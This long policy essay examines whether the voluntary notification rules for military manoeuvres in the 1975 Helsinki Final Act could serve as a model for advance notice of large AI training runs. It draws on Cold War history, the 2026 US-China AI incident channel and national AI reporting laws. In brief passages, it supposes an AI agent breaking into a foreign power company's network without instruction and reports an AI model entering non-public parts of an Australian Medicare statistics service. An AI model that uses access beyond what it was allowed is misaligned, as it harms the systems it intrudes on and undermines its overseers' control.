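# Helsinki-style voluntary notification as a model for transparency about large AI training runs

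## The 1975 notification rules and a version for AI training

Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975, at the end of two years of talks known as the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). The signatories were the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and every other European state except Albania. Most of the text concerns frontiers, human rights, trade and the general conduct of states towards one another. In one short part, the signatories promised to notify one another before their large military exercises and, if they chose, to invite foreign observers. The promise was politically binding, meaning that governments made it at a high level and expected one another to keep it, but it created no obligation under international law.

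Rival states are competing over artificial intelligence, and they know rather little about what happens in one another's data centres. A government can respond by assuming the worst. States could also try an AI version of the 1975 Helsinki promise and tell one another about the largest AI training projects before the work begins. Such a promise would impose no limits and would need no inspectors or ratified treaty, but it is less clear whether it would achieve anything.

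### The fear behind the rules

A confidence-building measure is a step meant to reduce misunderstanding between states without limiting what they may do, such as sharing information or giving notice. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Ioana Puscas, 2024) cites a broader United Nations definition, which covers any planned procedure for preventing hostilities, averting escalation, lowering military tension or building trust, and also includes agreed limits on exercises. The term entered diplomatic language with the Final Act, but the practice is older. *East–West Confidence-Building*, by the arms control analyst Richard Darilek, traces it to the European custom, before the First World War, of inviting foreign observers to exercises. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963, and in 1972 they agreed on how their warships should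 behave near one another.

Armies prepare for an attack and for an exercise in much the same way at first. Troops leave their barracks, draw fuel and ammunition, and gather in large formations, sometimes close to a border. A neighbouring state can mistake an exercise for an attack and mobilise against it, or grow so used to exercises that it mistakes a real attack for another one. In the preamble to the 1975 rules, the signatories described the danger as "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities", and thought it greatest where states "lack clear and timely information" about what the other side was doing.

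In Darilek's account, notice makes military activity less secret, which reduces suspicion and so lowers the chance that a state will go to war by mistake. Openness might also ease the fear of surprise attack and make it harder to use exercises to frighten a neighbour. Notification does not reduce any state's forces. Critics at the time objected that a state planning a surprise attack might lull its neighbour by announcing its preparations as an exercise and even inviting observers. Darilek thinks the 1975 measures offered no safeguard against this.

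Expectations were low, and neither superpower had much wanted the measures. Neutral and non-aligned European states had pushed for them. These states resented their exclusion from separate talks in Vienna about forces in Central Europe and insisted that the security part of the CSCE contain more than declarations of principle.

### What the states promised

The core rule in CSCE's *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) applied to "major military manoeuvres exceeding a total of 25,000 troops". A state planning one would notify all the other signatories through the usual diplomatic channels. Amphibious and airborne troops counted towards the total, and the rule applied whether the troops exercised alone or with ships and aircraft. The wording was softer for smaller combined manoeuvres with significant numbers of amphibious or airborne troops, for which notification "can also be given".

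States were to give notice at least 21 days before a manoeuvre started. If a state arranged a manoeuvre later than that, it only had to give notice at the earliest possible opportunity, and the text contains no test of whether the late arrangement was genuine.

A notice had to give only the name of the manoeuvre if it had one, its general purpose, the states taking part, the type and number of the forces, the area, and the estimated time-frame. States would add further details "if possible", particularly on the components of the forces and how long each would take part. A neighbour could learn from such a notice that 30,000 men from two countries would practise river crossings in a given region in early September, but the notice did not have to list their units or equipment.

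Geographic limits narrowed the rule considerably. It covered manoeuvres on the European territory of any signatory and, where applicable, in the adjoining sea area and air space. But a state whose territory extended beyond Europe, as the Soviet Union's and Turkey's did, had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of a frontier facing or shared with another European signatory. For the Soviet Union, this limited the requirement to a strip along its western edge, so an exercise of any size near Moscow needed no notice. Even within the 250 kilometres, a state extending beyond Europe did not have to give notice where the area also touched its frontier with a non-European state outside the agreement.

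Everything beyond the core rule was optional. States could notify others of smaller manoeuvres, especially neighbours near the area. They could also choose to give notice of major military movements, a category that the drafters left undefined and deferred for further consideration. A movement relocates forces for some purpose other than practice. Making notice of movements optional left a large gap, because most attacks begin with forces moving up to a border. A state could send 40,000 troops to a frontier without notifying anyone, as long as they held no exercise there.

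States had similar discretion over observers, whom they would invite "voluntarily and on a bilateral basis" in a spirit of reciprocity and goodwill. The host decided how many could come and set the procedures and conditions, and it agreed to provide facilities and hospitality. A state could comply by inviting two officers from one friendly neighbour and keeping them on a viewing platform.

The Helsinki Final Act records that notification "rests upon a voluntary basis". Darilek notes that the rules had no provision for verification, no legal force and not even agreed definitions. The Final Act also recognised that experience with the rules, together with further efforts, could lead the states to develop and enlarge them. They did so eleven years later in the Stockholm Document, which made on-site inspection compulsory.

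### Training runs and how to measure them

A modern AI model is a large collection of numbers. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves the model. Computers process enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the numbers a little at a time so that the model's outputs get better. For the biggest models, this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips.

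Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in a run. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have decimal places. To a first approximation,

training compute = number of chips × operations per second that each chip sustains × running time in seconds.

Suppose each chip sustains 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) operations a second, a plausible round figure for AI chips of the mid-2020s. A cluster of 100,000 such chips performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and would reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster a fifth of that size would need nearly five months.

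A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training compute is not the same as capability, just as a count of 25,000 troops does not distinguish conscripts from paratroops. But the people in charge can estimate compute before they begin, as they can a troop count.

### The AI proposals of 2021 to 2024

Several publications discuss confidence-building measures for AI. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021), an early and detailed report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, deals with military uses of AI. Its concerns include, for example, a drone in contested waters doing something its commanders never intended, or automation spreading into nuclear command. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that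 OpenAI held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. The workshop focused on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) also ran a project on these measures, led by Puscas. Its first paper, also titled *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), covered only military AI, while its 2024 report covered anything that bears on international security.

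None of their lists includes advance notice of training runs. The closest measure is Horowitz and Scharre's "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. States could use it to share information about deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas. Such a notice would concern a machine already built and about to operate near another state's. The rest of Horowitz and Scharre's list includes academic exchanges, codes of conduct, testing standards, visible markings on autonomous vehicles, and a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches.

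The workshop listed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, watermarks on AI-generated content, joint red teaming (deliberate attempts to find out what harmful things a model can do), table-top exercises, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. System cards are the closest in content to a Helsinki notice because they set out a model's intended uses, limitations and test results, but they describe a model that already exists. Shoker and colleagues concede that outsiders have trouble checking system cards and that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. Their historical examples include inviting observers to exercises and exchanging data on troop movements, but oddly they apply neither to AI training.

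The UNIDIR report discusses notification throughout its historical half, which makes it even odder that none of its ten suggestions for AI calls for states to announce anything they are about to build. Puscas records that a group of UN experts on outer space recommended notifying others of planned launches, of manoeuvres that might endanger other spacecraft, and of dangerous re-entries. The suggestions for AI include national strategies, talks between armed forces, legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, shared testing practices and a UN expert group.

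The most likely explanation is that these writers were looking mostly at AI in use. A training run hurts nobody while it is under way, and it does not cross a border. Some writers also question whether Cold War measures are a good model for AI. Puscas warns that they may be poor templates because AI scales easily and has uses in many fields, and Horowitz and Scharre point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike a missile or a submarine. This doubt is fair for AI as a whole, but it applies less to the largest training runs. Those runs are few and expensive, and they occupy identifiable buildings for weeks, which makes them more like military manoeuvres than like software.

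More recent writers have paid closer attention to AI development itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes the question of whether international agreements could raise confidence that AI is not being developed secretly or in hardened facilities. One argument for a joint project of the United States and its allies, given in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), is that it could reassure adversaries that there were no secret computing clusters or training runs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats confidence-building measures as the tool for a period when arms control may be premature, and expects frontier models to reach military systems through partnerships between AI companies and defence contractors. Governments have also begun to act, though on a different measure.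 China and the United States agreed in September 2026 on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

One has to turn to a much harsher instrument to find an actual duty to report training runs in advance. *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty would require each party to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an international agency before it starts, and to hand over all the training code and an estimate of the total compute. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, so advance reporting is the lower tier of a legally binding prohibition. A run of 10^26 FLOP, which a state might merely be asked to announce under a Helsinki-style promise, would be a hundred times the treaty's limit.

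### An illustrative clause

The following illustrative clause adapts the 1975 rule by replacing the military manoeuvre with a training run. It does not come from any government or from any of the proposals above.

> The participating States will notify one another at least 21 days before the start of any AI training run expected to exceed 10^26 FLOP. The notice will include the developer, the general purpose of the run, its approximate size, and its expected start and end dates. The participating States will invite observers from other participating States at their own discretion.

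Suppose a company plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, starting on 1 March, on the cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier. The run would last about 87 days. The company's government would have to tell the other states by 8 February. The notice would fit in a few lines, giving the company's name, the type of model ("general-purpose model"), the approximate compute (3 × 10^26 FLOP) and the dates (1 March to late May).

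The substitution is imperfect. In 1975, the government that gave notice also commanded the troops. Most developers of foundation models are not governments, as Shoker and colleagues stress, so a state would first have to learn of a run from a company, and nothing in the clause requires the company to disclose it. The word "expected" also matters, because a developer can lengthen, cut short or restart a run while it is in progress, whereas a general staff decides how many troops will take part and can count them on the day.

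The clause also leaves out location, which the 1975 notices had to include. Location mattered for armies because 30,000 troops are more threatening beside a border than in the interior, but training a model near a border doesn't make it more dangerous to the neighbouring country. Including the location would still be useful, because a rival could then observe the site by satellite.

Three features of the 1975 text have no counterpart in the AI training clause: the geographical zone, the optional notice of smaller manoeuvres, and the optional notice of movements. The last may matter most. If training a model is like a military exercise, then deploying it in a company's products or an army's command posts is closer to a troop movement. The clause does not cover deployment, and the 1975 rules were firm only about exercises.

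### The argument from precedent

The case for such a clause runs by analogy from 1975 to the present, and it has five premises.

1. A political promise can bind rivals. States that distrust one another will treat an undertaking without legal force as something they have to keep.
2. The activity can be defined and measured. Each state can tell, before a run begins, whether it falls under the rule, and all of them will give the same answer.
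3. Notice reduces dangerous misperception. A state that hears of a run in advance is less likely to misjudge its rival, or to act rashly on the misjudgement, than a state that finds out by other means.
4. States will comply well enough to be believed. Some notices may be late or thin, but not so many that the rest become worthless.
5. Voluntary notice can grow into verification, meaning procedures that let one party check another's statements without relying on its word.

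The conclusion is that states competing over AI should begin with voluntary notice of large training runs, both for its own sake and as a first step towards stronger measures.

The Cold War record is better evidence on some of these premises than on others. It is good evidence about political promises between enemies, because the states that made one in 1975 were enemies. Later experience partly supports the same conclusion. At a UNIDIR workshop, specialists in several fields of disarmament told Puscas that even voluntary undertakings create an expectation of compliance, and that states that abruptly dropped a decades-old practice met with stern reactions. The same specialists also described poor compliance under the Biological Weapons Convention, where states exchange information on laboratories and outbreaks by filling in forms. The returns have been scant and inconsistent, partly because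 states lack trained staff but more because they are unwilling.

The 1975 rules don't help determine whether a training run can be defined and measured. Soldiers can be counted, but whether computation can be counted depends on chips and software. The premise that notice corrects misperception applies only partly to AI training. In theory, notice of military exercises worked because the feared attack was usually not happening, and notice let a state show this. A government that fears its rival's next model may be afraid of something that really is happening, in which case a truthful notice would not correct a misperception.

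The fifth premise is that states which begin by voluntarily telling one another a few facts will later agree to let one another verify them. The other four premises together would justify giving notice even if this never happened. But without the claim about misperception, there is little reason for the clause except what it might lead to, so the case for it would depend on the fifth premise.

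## What a politically binding promise commits a state to

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law. A state that breaks a treaty acts unlawfully. It must stop and may owe compensation, and the injured state may respond with measures that would otherwise be unlawful. None of this follows when a state breaks a politically binding commitment. The other governments can protest, stop honoring their own commitments, or retaliate in ways the law already allowed.

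The signatories of the Final Act took care to make it a political commitment rather than a legal one. They wrote in its closing clauses that it was not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, under which states register treaties. The words "politically binding" came later, in the Stockholm Document of 1986.

Governments and companies also use similar language for weaker or different kinds of commitment. A government's statement of intent, such as one saying that it supports openness about AI, describes an attitude, and hardly any later action would clearly contradict it. A domestic law has much more force because courts apply it to people and companies, but the legislature can repeal it without consulting any foreign government. A company that breaks its own pledge, such as a promise to test its models before release, may be embarrassed, but no state has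 broken a promise.

One test of a real commitment is whether another government could call a particular act or omission a breach. Only some of the Final Act's provisions pass this test. States "will notify" large manoeuvres, so holding one without notice was a breach. But they "may at their own discretion" notify major movements, so a state could move an army without notice and still keep its promise. The rule on observers mixes the two, since states "will invite" them, but voluntarily. In the illustrative clause, too, giving notice is a commitment, while inviting observers is close to a courtesy.

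The Final Act describes notification as resting on a voluntary basis, which seems to conflict with its wording that states "will notify". The two are consistent if "voluntary" means that states chose to take on the duty, not that they could ignore it for a particular exercise. A government looking for an excuse not to notify could still read "voluntary" in the second sense.

### Why states make such promises and keep them

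Two years after Helsinki, the international lawyer Oscar Schachter argued in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977) that a political agreement changes what governments may properly demand of one another. Once a state has made a promise about some part of its conduct, it can no longer dismiss questions about that conduct as interference in its own affairs.

Reciprocity gives the promise some force, because a state that stops sending notices can expect to stop receiving them. This deterrent is weaker when the notices contain little useful information. Reputation matters most when a state wants other promises kept. The Soviet Union had wanted the Final Act mainly for its language on the inviolability of frontiers, and treating the military provisions as worthless would have invited other states to treat the provisions on frontiers the same way. A promise to give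 notice of AI training runs would lack this protection if it were not part of a broader agreement.

Review meetings give states a set time to discuss whether they have kept their promises. The Final Act scheduled the first for Belgrade in 1977, and another opened in Madrid in 1980. A government that had given no notice of an exercise knew that its diplomats would have to meet the states it had failed to tell. Without such a meeting, nobody in particular has to raise a lapse or answer for it.

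Governments often prefer promises of this kind to treaties. The political scientist Charles Lipson, in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), gave the main reasons: informal agreements are quicker to reach, need no ratification, attract less attention and are easier to change. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, while a president can quickly make a political commitment without a Senate vote. Speed is especially appealing in AI, where a treaty that took five years to negotiate and ratify might describe technology no longer in use.

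A real drawback of politically binding promises is that states can easily leave them. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was a set of political commitments, and the United States left it in 2018 simply by announcing its withdrawal. A legally binding agreement would have slowed the departure but might not have prevented it. In 2019, the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after giving the required six months' notice.

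### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The nearest current case is a promise that the United States and China made in September 2026, which began as an American proposal. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent then told reporters that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, whose officials also negotiate tariffs.

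President Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of the results. The seventh point in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and says the two countries agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a passage from the White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The wording is nearly the same, except that the exchange was to happen "by" November and the subject is "SI".

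SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless as long as the two terms mean the same thing. But if American officials came to reserve "SI" for the most advanced systems, the Chinese text would cover an accident with an ordinary model and the American text would not.

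Bessent's word "notification" appears in neither passage. Both governments agreed to a channel for sending messages, but not to send one in any stated circumstances. A government could therefore call the other's failure to set up the channel a breach, but not a failure to use it once it was working. Without a deadline, it would also be hard to say when the failure to set up the channel became a breach.

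The line lacks the details that would make it a duty to warn. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what notice each side would give. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what counted as reportable or what either side should do after an alert. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a personal commentary on a Chinese business site and so a weaker source, adds that Bessent led for the Americans while no Chinese office had openly taken charge of the line. It says the main dispute was over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and that China did not want Washington to settle the definition alone.

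The same commentary retells a CNN story that suggests what such an incident might look like. In spring 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN published the story two days before the New York talks, but neither government has linked the incident to the channel. It is also unclear whether the channel would have covered the incident, since no model had escaped or attacked anything.

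Chinese commentators have asked for more precise rules. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, argued that the two countries must settle which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The 1975 rules set no consequences for failing to report. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been short in September and that specific questions would be left for November.

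The American agenda Bessent gave on 10 November included rapid warnings of serious incidents, human oversight, and ways to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent then told CNBC the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told NBC that both favoured "minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

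The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the incident channel nor the military agreement that Bessent described. It reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship in general. Late in the month, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work. It is difficult to hold a government to a promise that only its rival has announced. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments recorded the understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

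It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. As of 17 November, EconoTimes reported, the governments had still not announced a separate date for it. A week later, the caption to an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the dialogue took place. If it did not, the two countries failed to keep the only promise about AI in the September texts that had a date. Their leaders' next chance to repair this is the G20 summit in Miami in December. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), Ng expected them to meet again there.

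As a precedent, the episode is good evidence that the two leading AI powers will make a political promise about AI during a dispute over chips, but it is not yet evidence that they will keep one. They have promised very little that either could fail to do.

### Warnings after an incident and notice before a run

The September texts deal with incidents, while the illustrative clause deals with planned activity. A legally binding 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war covered both. Each state had to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and to announce in advance the launch of any missile that would travel beyond its own territory towards the other.

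A warning can keep one state from mistaking another's accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network without being told to. Chinese officials would probably suspect an American attack, and a prompt call from Washington might stop them from retaliating. Advance notice of training runs would not help, because knowing that a company began a run in March does not show who entered the network in July. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to warn and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could still take a technical accident for an attack.

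Warnings about incidents are hard to send. Officials have to decide within hours whether an event is serious, before they know what happened, and sending a warning means admitting that something went wrong. A state can give notice of planned training runs on a schedule and without accusing anyone. A promise to do so is therefore easier to keep, though it may be less useful.

Routine notices could help with another weakness of crisis lines, their rare use, because offices that exchanged notices every few weeks would at least know whom to call. Lim and Kok recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that the AI alert system could work as an easily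 achievable confidence-building measure for both countries, but he questioned whether the two governments would use it effectively.

Some of the ideas for the next round cover events that a developer can plan, rather than incidents. Bessent wants to discuss assessing systems before deployment, and Abiri proposes that the two countries discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Both proposals concern release, which happens after the training run is over.

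### What governments know about company training runs

If a company planned a training run for 1 March, its government would need to learn of it in time to give notice by 8 February. If the company did not tell the government, officials would have to work it out from chip orders, electricity contracts or intelligence.

Governments can be among the last to hear even when something goes wrong. EconoTimes reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during what the company called an internal training and evaluation exercise. Australia's government did not learn of this until September, according to *Information Age*. Washington could not have used a hotline to alert Australia during those months unless OpenAI had told Washington first.

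Several jurisdictions now require or encourage AI developers to report to the authorities, but the rules differ in what triggers a report. The table covers the EU's AI Act, two American state laws (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act), the federal framework of June 2026 and China's 2023 measures on generative AI.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Trigger | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | General-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of the developer knowing that it will |
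| EU AI Act | European Commission | Serious incident involving such a model | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident involving a model above 10^26 FLOP | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Safety incident involving a model above 10^26 FLOP | 72 hours |
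| US framework of June 2026 (voluntary) | Federal government | Planned release of a leading model | Access up to 30 days before release |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Cyberspace Administration of China | Public service able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and registration, in practice before launch |

Only the EU has a rule that could require developers to give notice before training starts. According to the Act's preamble, developers allocate computing power well in advance and can know before a run ends whether it will cross the threshold. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total computing power before they begin the main training run. A company that settled its plans in early January for a run in March would have to notify Brussels by late January, early enough to satisfy the clause. But a company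 that decided and started in the same week could lawfully report after the start.

The duty also applies to American and Chinese companies that intend to offer their models in Europe. The Commission might therefore learn of an American run that no law required anyone to report to the US government. The rule might not cover a model that a company trained only for its own use.

Under California's law, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, but it does not have to tell the state that it has started. It publishes a report when it deploys the model. The largest developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could disclose the existence of an unreleased model, but they would do so after training, and the office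 has no role in foreign policy. New York's law similarly concentrates on incidents, with a shorter deadline for reporting them.

The federal framework rests on an executive order that disclaims any licensing requirement. According to an October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for part of June, and the resulting arrangement is a licensing system in practice. Even so, the framework gives officials access at the pre-release stage, possibly months after the run that the clause covers has ended.

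China's measures apply to services that companies offer to the public and expressly exclude research and development that stays in-house. The Chinese government may well learn about large runs informally, given its influence over companies and data centres. But other governments would have no way of knowing whether it had, so if China gave no notice of a run, they could not tell whether it was concealing the run or did not know about it.

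### Whether a state can promise what it does not control

A critic of the clause could object that a government should not promise to announce what private companies will do. Lim and Kok consider the absence of private companies a gap in the US-China mechanism. Their absence would matter more for notice of training runs, because only the companies can predict them.

Part of the objection applies only to a promise to limit training, which would require the state to have the power to stop a company. To keep a promise to notify, a state only needs to learn of training runs in time, and it can require companies by law to report them.

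The United States has already tried to make companies report large training runs. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports on ongoing and planned training of the most powerful models. The department's proposed rule of September 2024 would have made companies report every quarter on any run above 10^26 FLOP that they were conducting or planned to begin within six months. Those reports would have supplied almost all the information the clause calls for. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

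States already report private companies' activities in other fields. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare the planned activities of certain private chemical plants at least 60 days before the year begins, and they pass domestic laws to obtain the figures. Under the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, which is a political commitment rather than a treaty, states undertake to notify one another before they launch ballistic missiles or space rockets. The United States said in 2010 that its notices would cover commercial launches as well as NASA's. Launch companies need a federal licence, so the government already has the information. China has not subscribed to the code.

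If notification depends on domestic law, a legislature or regulator has to act first, so the clause loses some of the speed that made a political promise attractive. Executive action is faster, but one signature can end it, as happened in January 2025. According to Yuyuan Tantian, Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, has suggested that California could go first and build trust before Washington acts. The state could easily amend its existing law to require notice of planned runs. But it has no authority to commit the United States, and most of the other signatories would want a promise from Washington.

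Confidentiality is a harder problem. A company may be willing to tell its own government about a training run but object when that government passes the details to China. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and lets it share confidential information with foreign regulators only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A Helsinki-style notice is brief, so it might avoid this problem, but a company could reasonably think that the start date and size of its next run are exactly what its competitors want to know.

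Rented computing power raises the question of which government should give notice. The question was easier for military manoeuvres, because troops belonged to a government even when they trained on another's territory. The American restrictions announced in November 2026 also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent advanced chips, according to AsiaOne. If a Chinese company had trained a model on such chips in a third country, China might have known about the company's plan and the host country about the electricity use, without either having all the information.

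The wording of the clause can affect whether a state tries to find out about training runs. If a state promises to notify every run above the threshold, it is responsible for finding out about them, and an unreported run counts against it even if the company never told the government. If it promises to notify only the runs it knows about, it can plead ignorance, and a government that would rather not notify has a reason to stop asking companies about their runs. The first version is better, but a state could not honestly accept it without a domestic rule requiring companies to report their runs.

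### What governments have said they would accept

Puscas's 2024 report includes a survey of a group of UN member states on the acceptability and likely impact of confidence-building measures for AI. The results apply to the measures she had listed, which did not include advance notice of training, so the survey does not settle whether governments would accept it.

Their positions in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which have gone on for years, are more informative. Puscas records that governments with very different aims there all supported confidence-building measures but meant different things by this. The non-aligned states insisted that such measures must not replace a legally binding instrument, and Pakistan argued that they make sense only against a background of binding rules. Türkiye wanted to put them first, as part of a step-by-step approach, while Russia simply referred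 to their role in collective security. The United Kingdom said that a binding instrument could not replace confidence-building measures, and that states would still need them to implement any instrument they might agree on.

A proposal for voluntary notice of training runs would probably attract the same broad but shallow support. Some governments could welcome it as a substitute for binding rules, while others could accept it only as a first step toward them. The Final Act dealt with a similar disagreement by making modest promises that were firm enough to review and leaving their expansion to later meetings. The US-China texts provide for a dialogue in place of those meetings, but so far they contain no promise about training that the dialogue could review.

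## Which AI activity would trigger a notice

The 1975 rule required states to give notice of large manoeuvres but let them decide whether to give notice of large movements. A state that wanted to keep an activity quiet therefore had a reason to call it a movement. Both kinds of activity had caused alarm, according to the OSCE, the CSCE's successor.

Drafters of an AI rule would also have to choose which activity to name. The illustrative clause names the training run, but a rival might care more about other stages of a model's life cycle. Developers use several terms for most of those stages.

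### Whether Reforger was a movement or a manoeuvre

Once a year, usually in autumn, the United States practised reinforcing Western Europe in an exercise called Reforger, short for "Return of Forces to Germany". *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact* (Blackwill and Legro, 1989) describes how one or two divisions, about 17,000 to 35,000 soldiers, flew across the Atlantic, drew weapons and vehicles from stores already in Europe, and travelled to the areas where they would fight in a war. They then normally joined American and allied units in a large field manoeuvre. Reforger was thus a movement followed by a manoeuvre, though one could also have argued that the first part was itself a manoeuvre.

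American officials noticed this. Unredacted, a blog about declassified American records, describes State Department cables on how to handle the new rules in 1976. Political advisers in the State and Defense Departments believed that the United States would not have to notify the Soviet Union if they described Reforger as "a military movement". The idea suited the alliance's earlier aims, since the Allies had made sure that the measures would not inhibit their reinforcement plans and exercises, according to NATO's *Confidence Building Measures*, a declassified internal paper.

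The cables are evidence of what officials considered, but they do not establish that the United States ever withheld a notice on this ground. In 1975 it seems to have given notice instead. Blackwill and Legro, who take their figures mostly from published notifications, list Reforger 75 as an American exercise of more than 50,000 troops. The US State Department's *CSCE/CBM's* (1977), a background paper on Soviet policy, records that even *Pravda* accepted that NATO had properly notified its exercises that autumn.

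The evidence for 1983 is less clear. In that year's Reforger, 170 flights under radio silence brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. Unredacted calls it unlikely that the United States had dropped the 1976 idea and told the Soviet Union about the exercise. But *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1984), the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists notices from that year which suggest that Moscow did hear about the manoeuvres. On 30 August 1983, West Germany gave notice of Confident Enterprise, with 62,000 troops, and West Germany and the Netherlands each gave notice of Atlantic Lion, with 41,000. Both manoeuvres began 21 days later, on 20 September.

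The list does not include the United States as a notifying state, nor does it include the name Reforger. Most likely, the host governments announced the field manoeuvres that the arriving Americans joined, and nobody announced the airlift separately. This is consistent with Hansard's *NATO exercises*, in which a British defence minister told Parliament that the NATO nations involved notified all manoeuvres in Europe above 25,000 troops. The notices might show what Moscow learned about the American reinforcements, but Unredacted was still waiting for the 1983 cables when it published its account.

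In November 1983, about six weeks after those manoeuvres, NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some historians believe that Soviet leaders thought the exercise might be cover for a real attack. Unredacted argues that notifying the Soviet Union of that year's exercises would have done much to prevent such a misreading.

This is doubtful. Able Archer was a command-post exercise, which tests headquarters and communications and, as Blackwill and Legro explain, needs only a limited number of combat troops. The 25,000-troop rule probably did not apply to it under either name, and the exercise is not on SIPRI's list. However, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, says the Soviet Union "had been notified of the exercise". If so, the notice may have come through another channel.

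Historians also disagree about whether there was a scare. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that most of the evidence for one comes from a single KGB defector, Oleg Gordievsky, and that the historians who have made most use of Eastern European archives reject the story most firmly. A 1990 review for the White House took the danger more seriously but acknowledged that it was hard to tell how worried the Soviets were. None of these sources documents a link between the "movement" idea and the events of November 1983.

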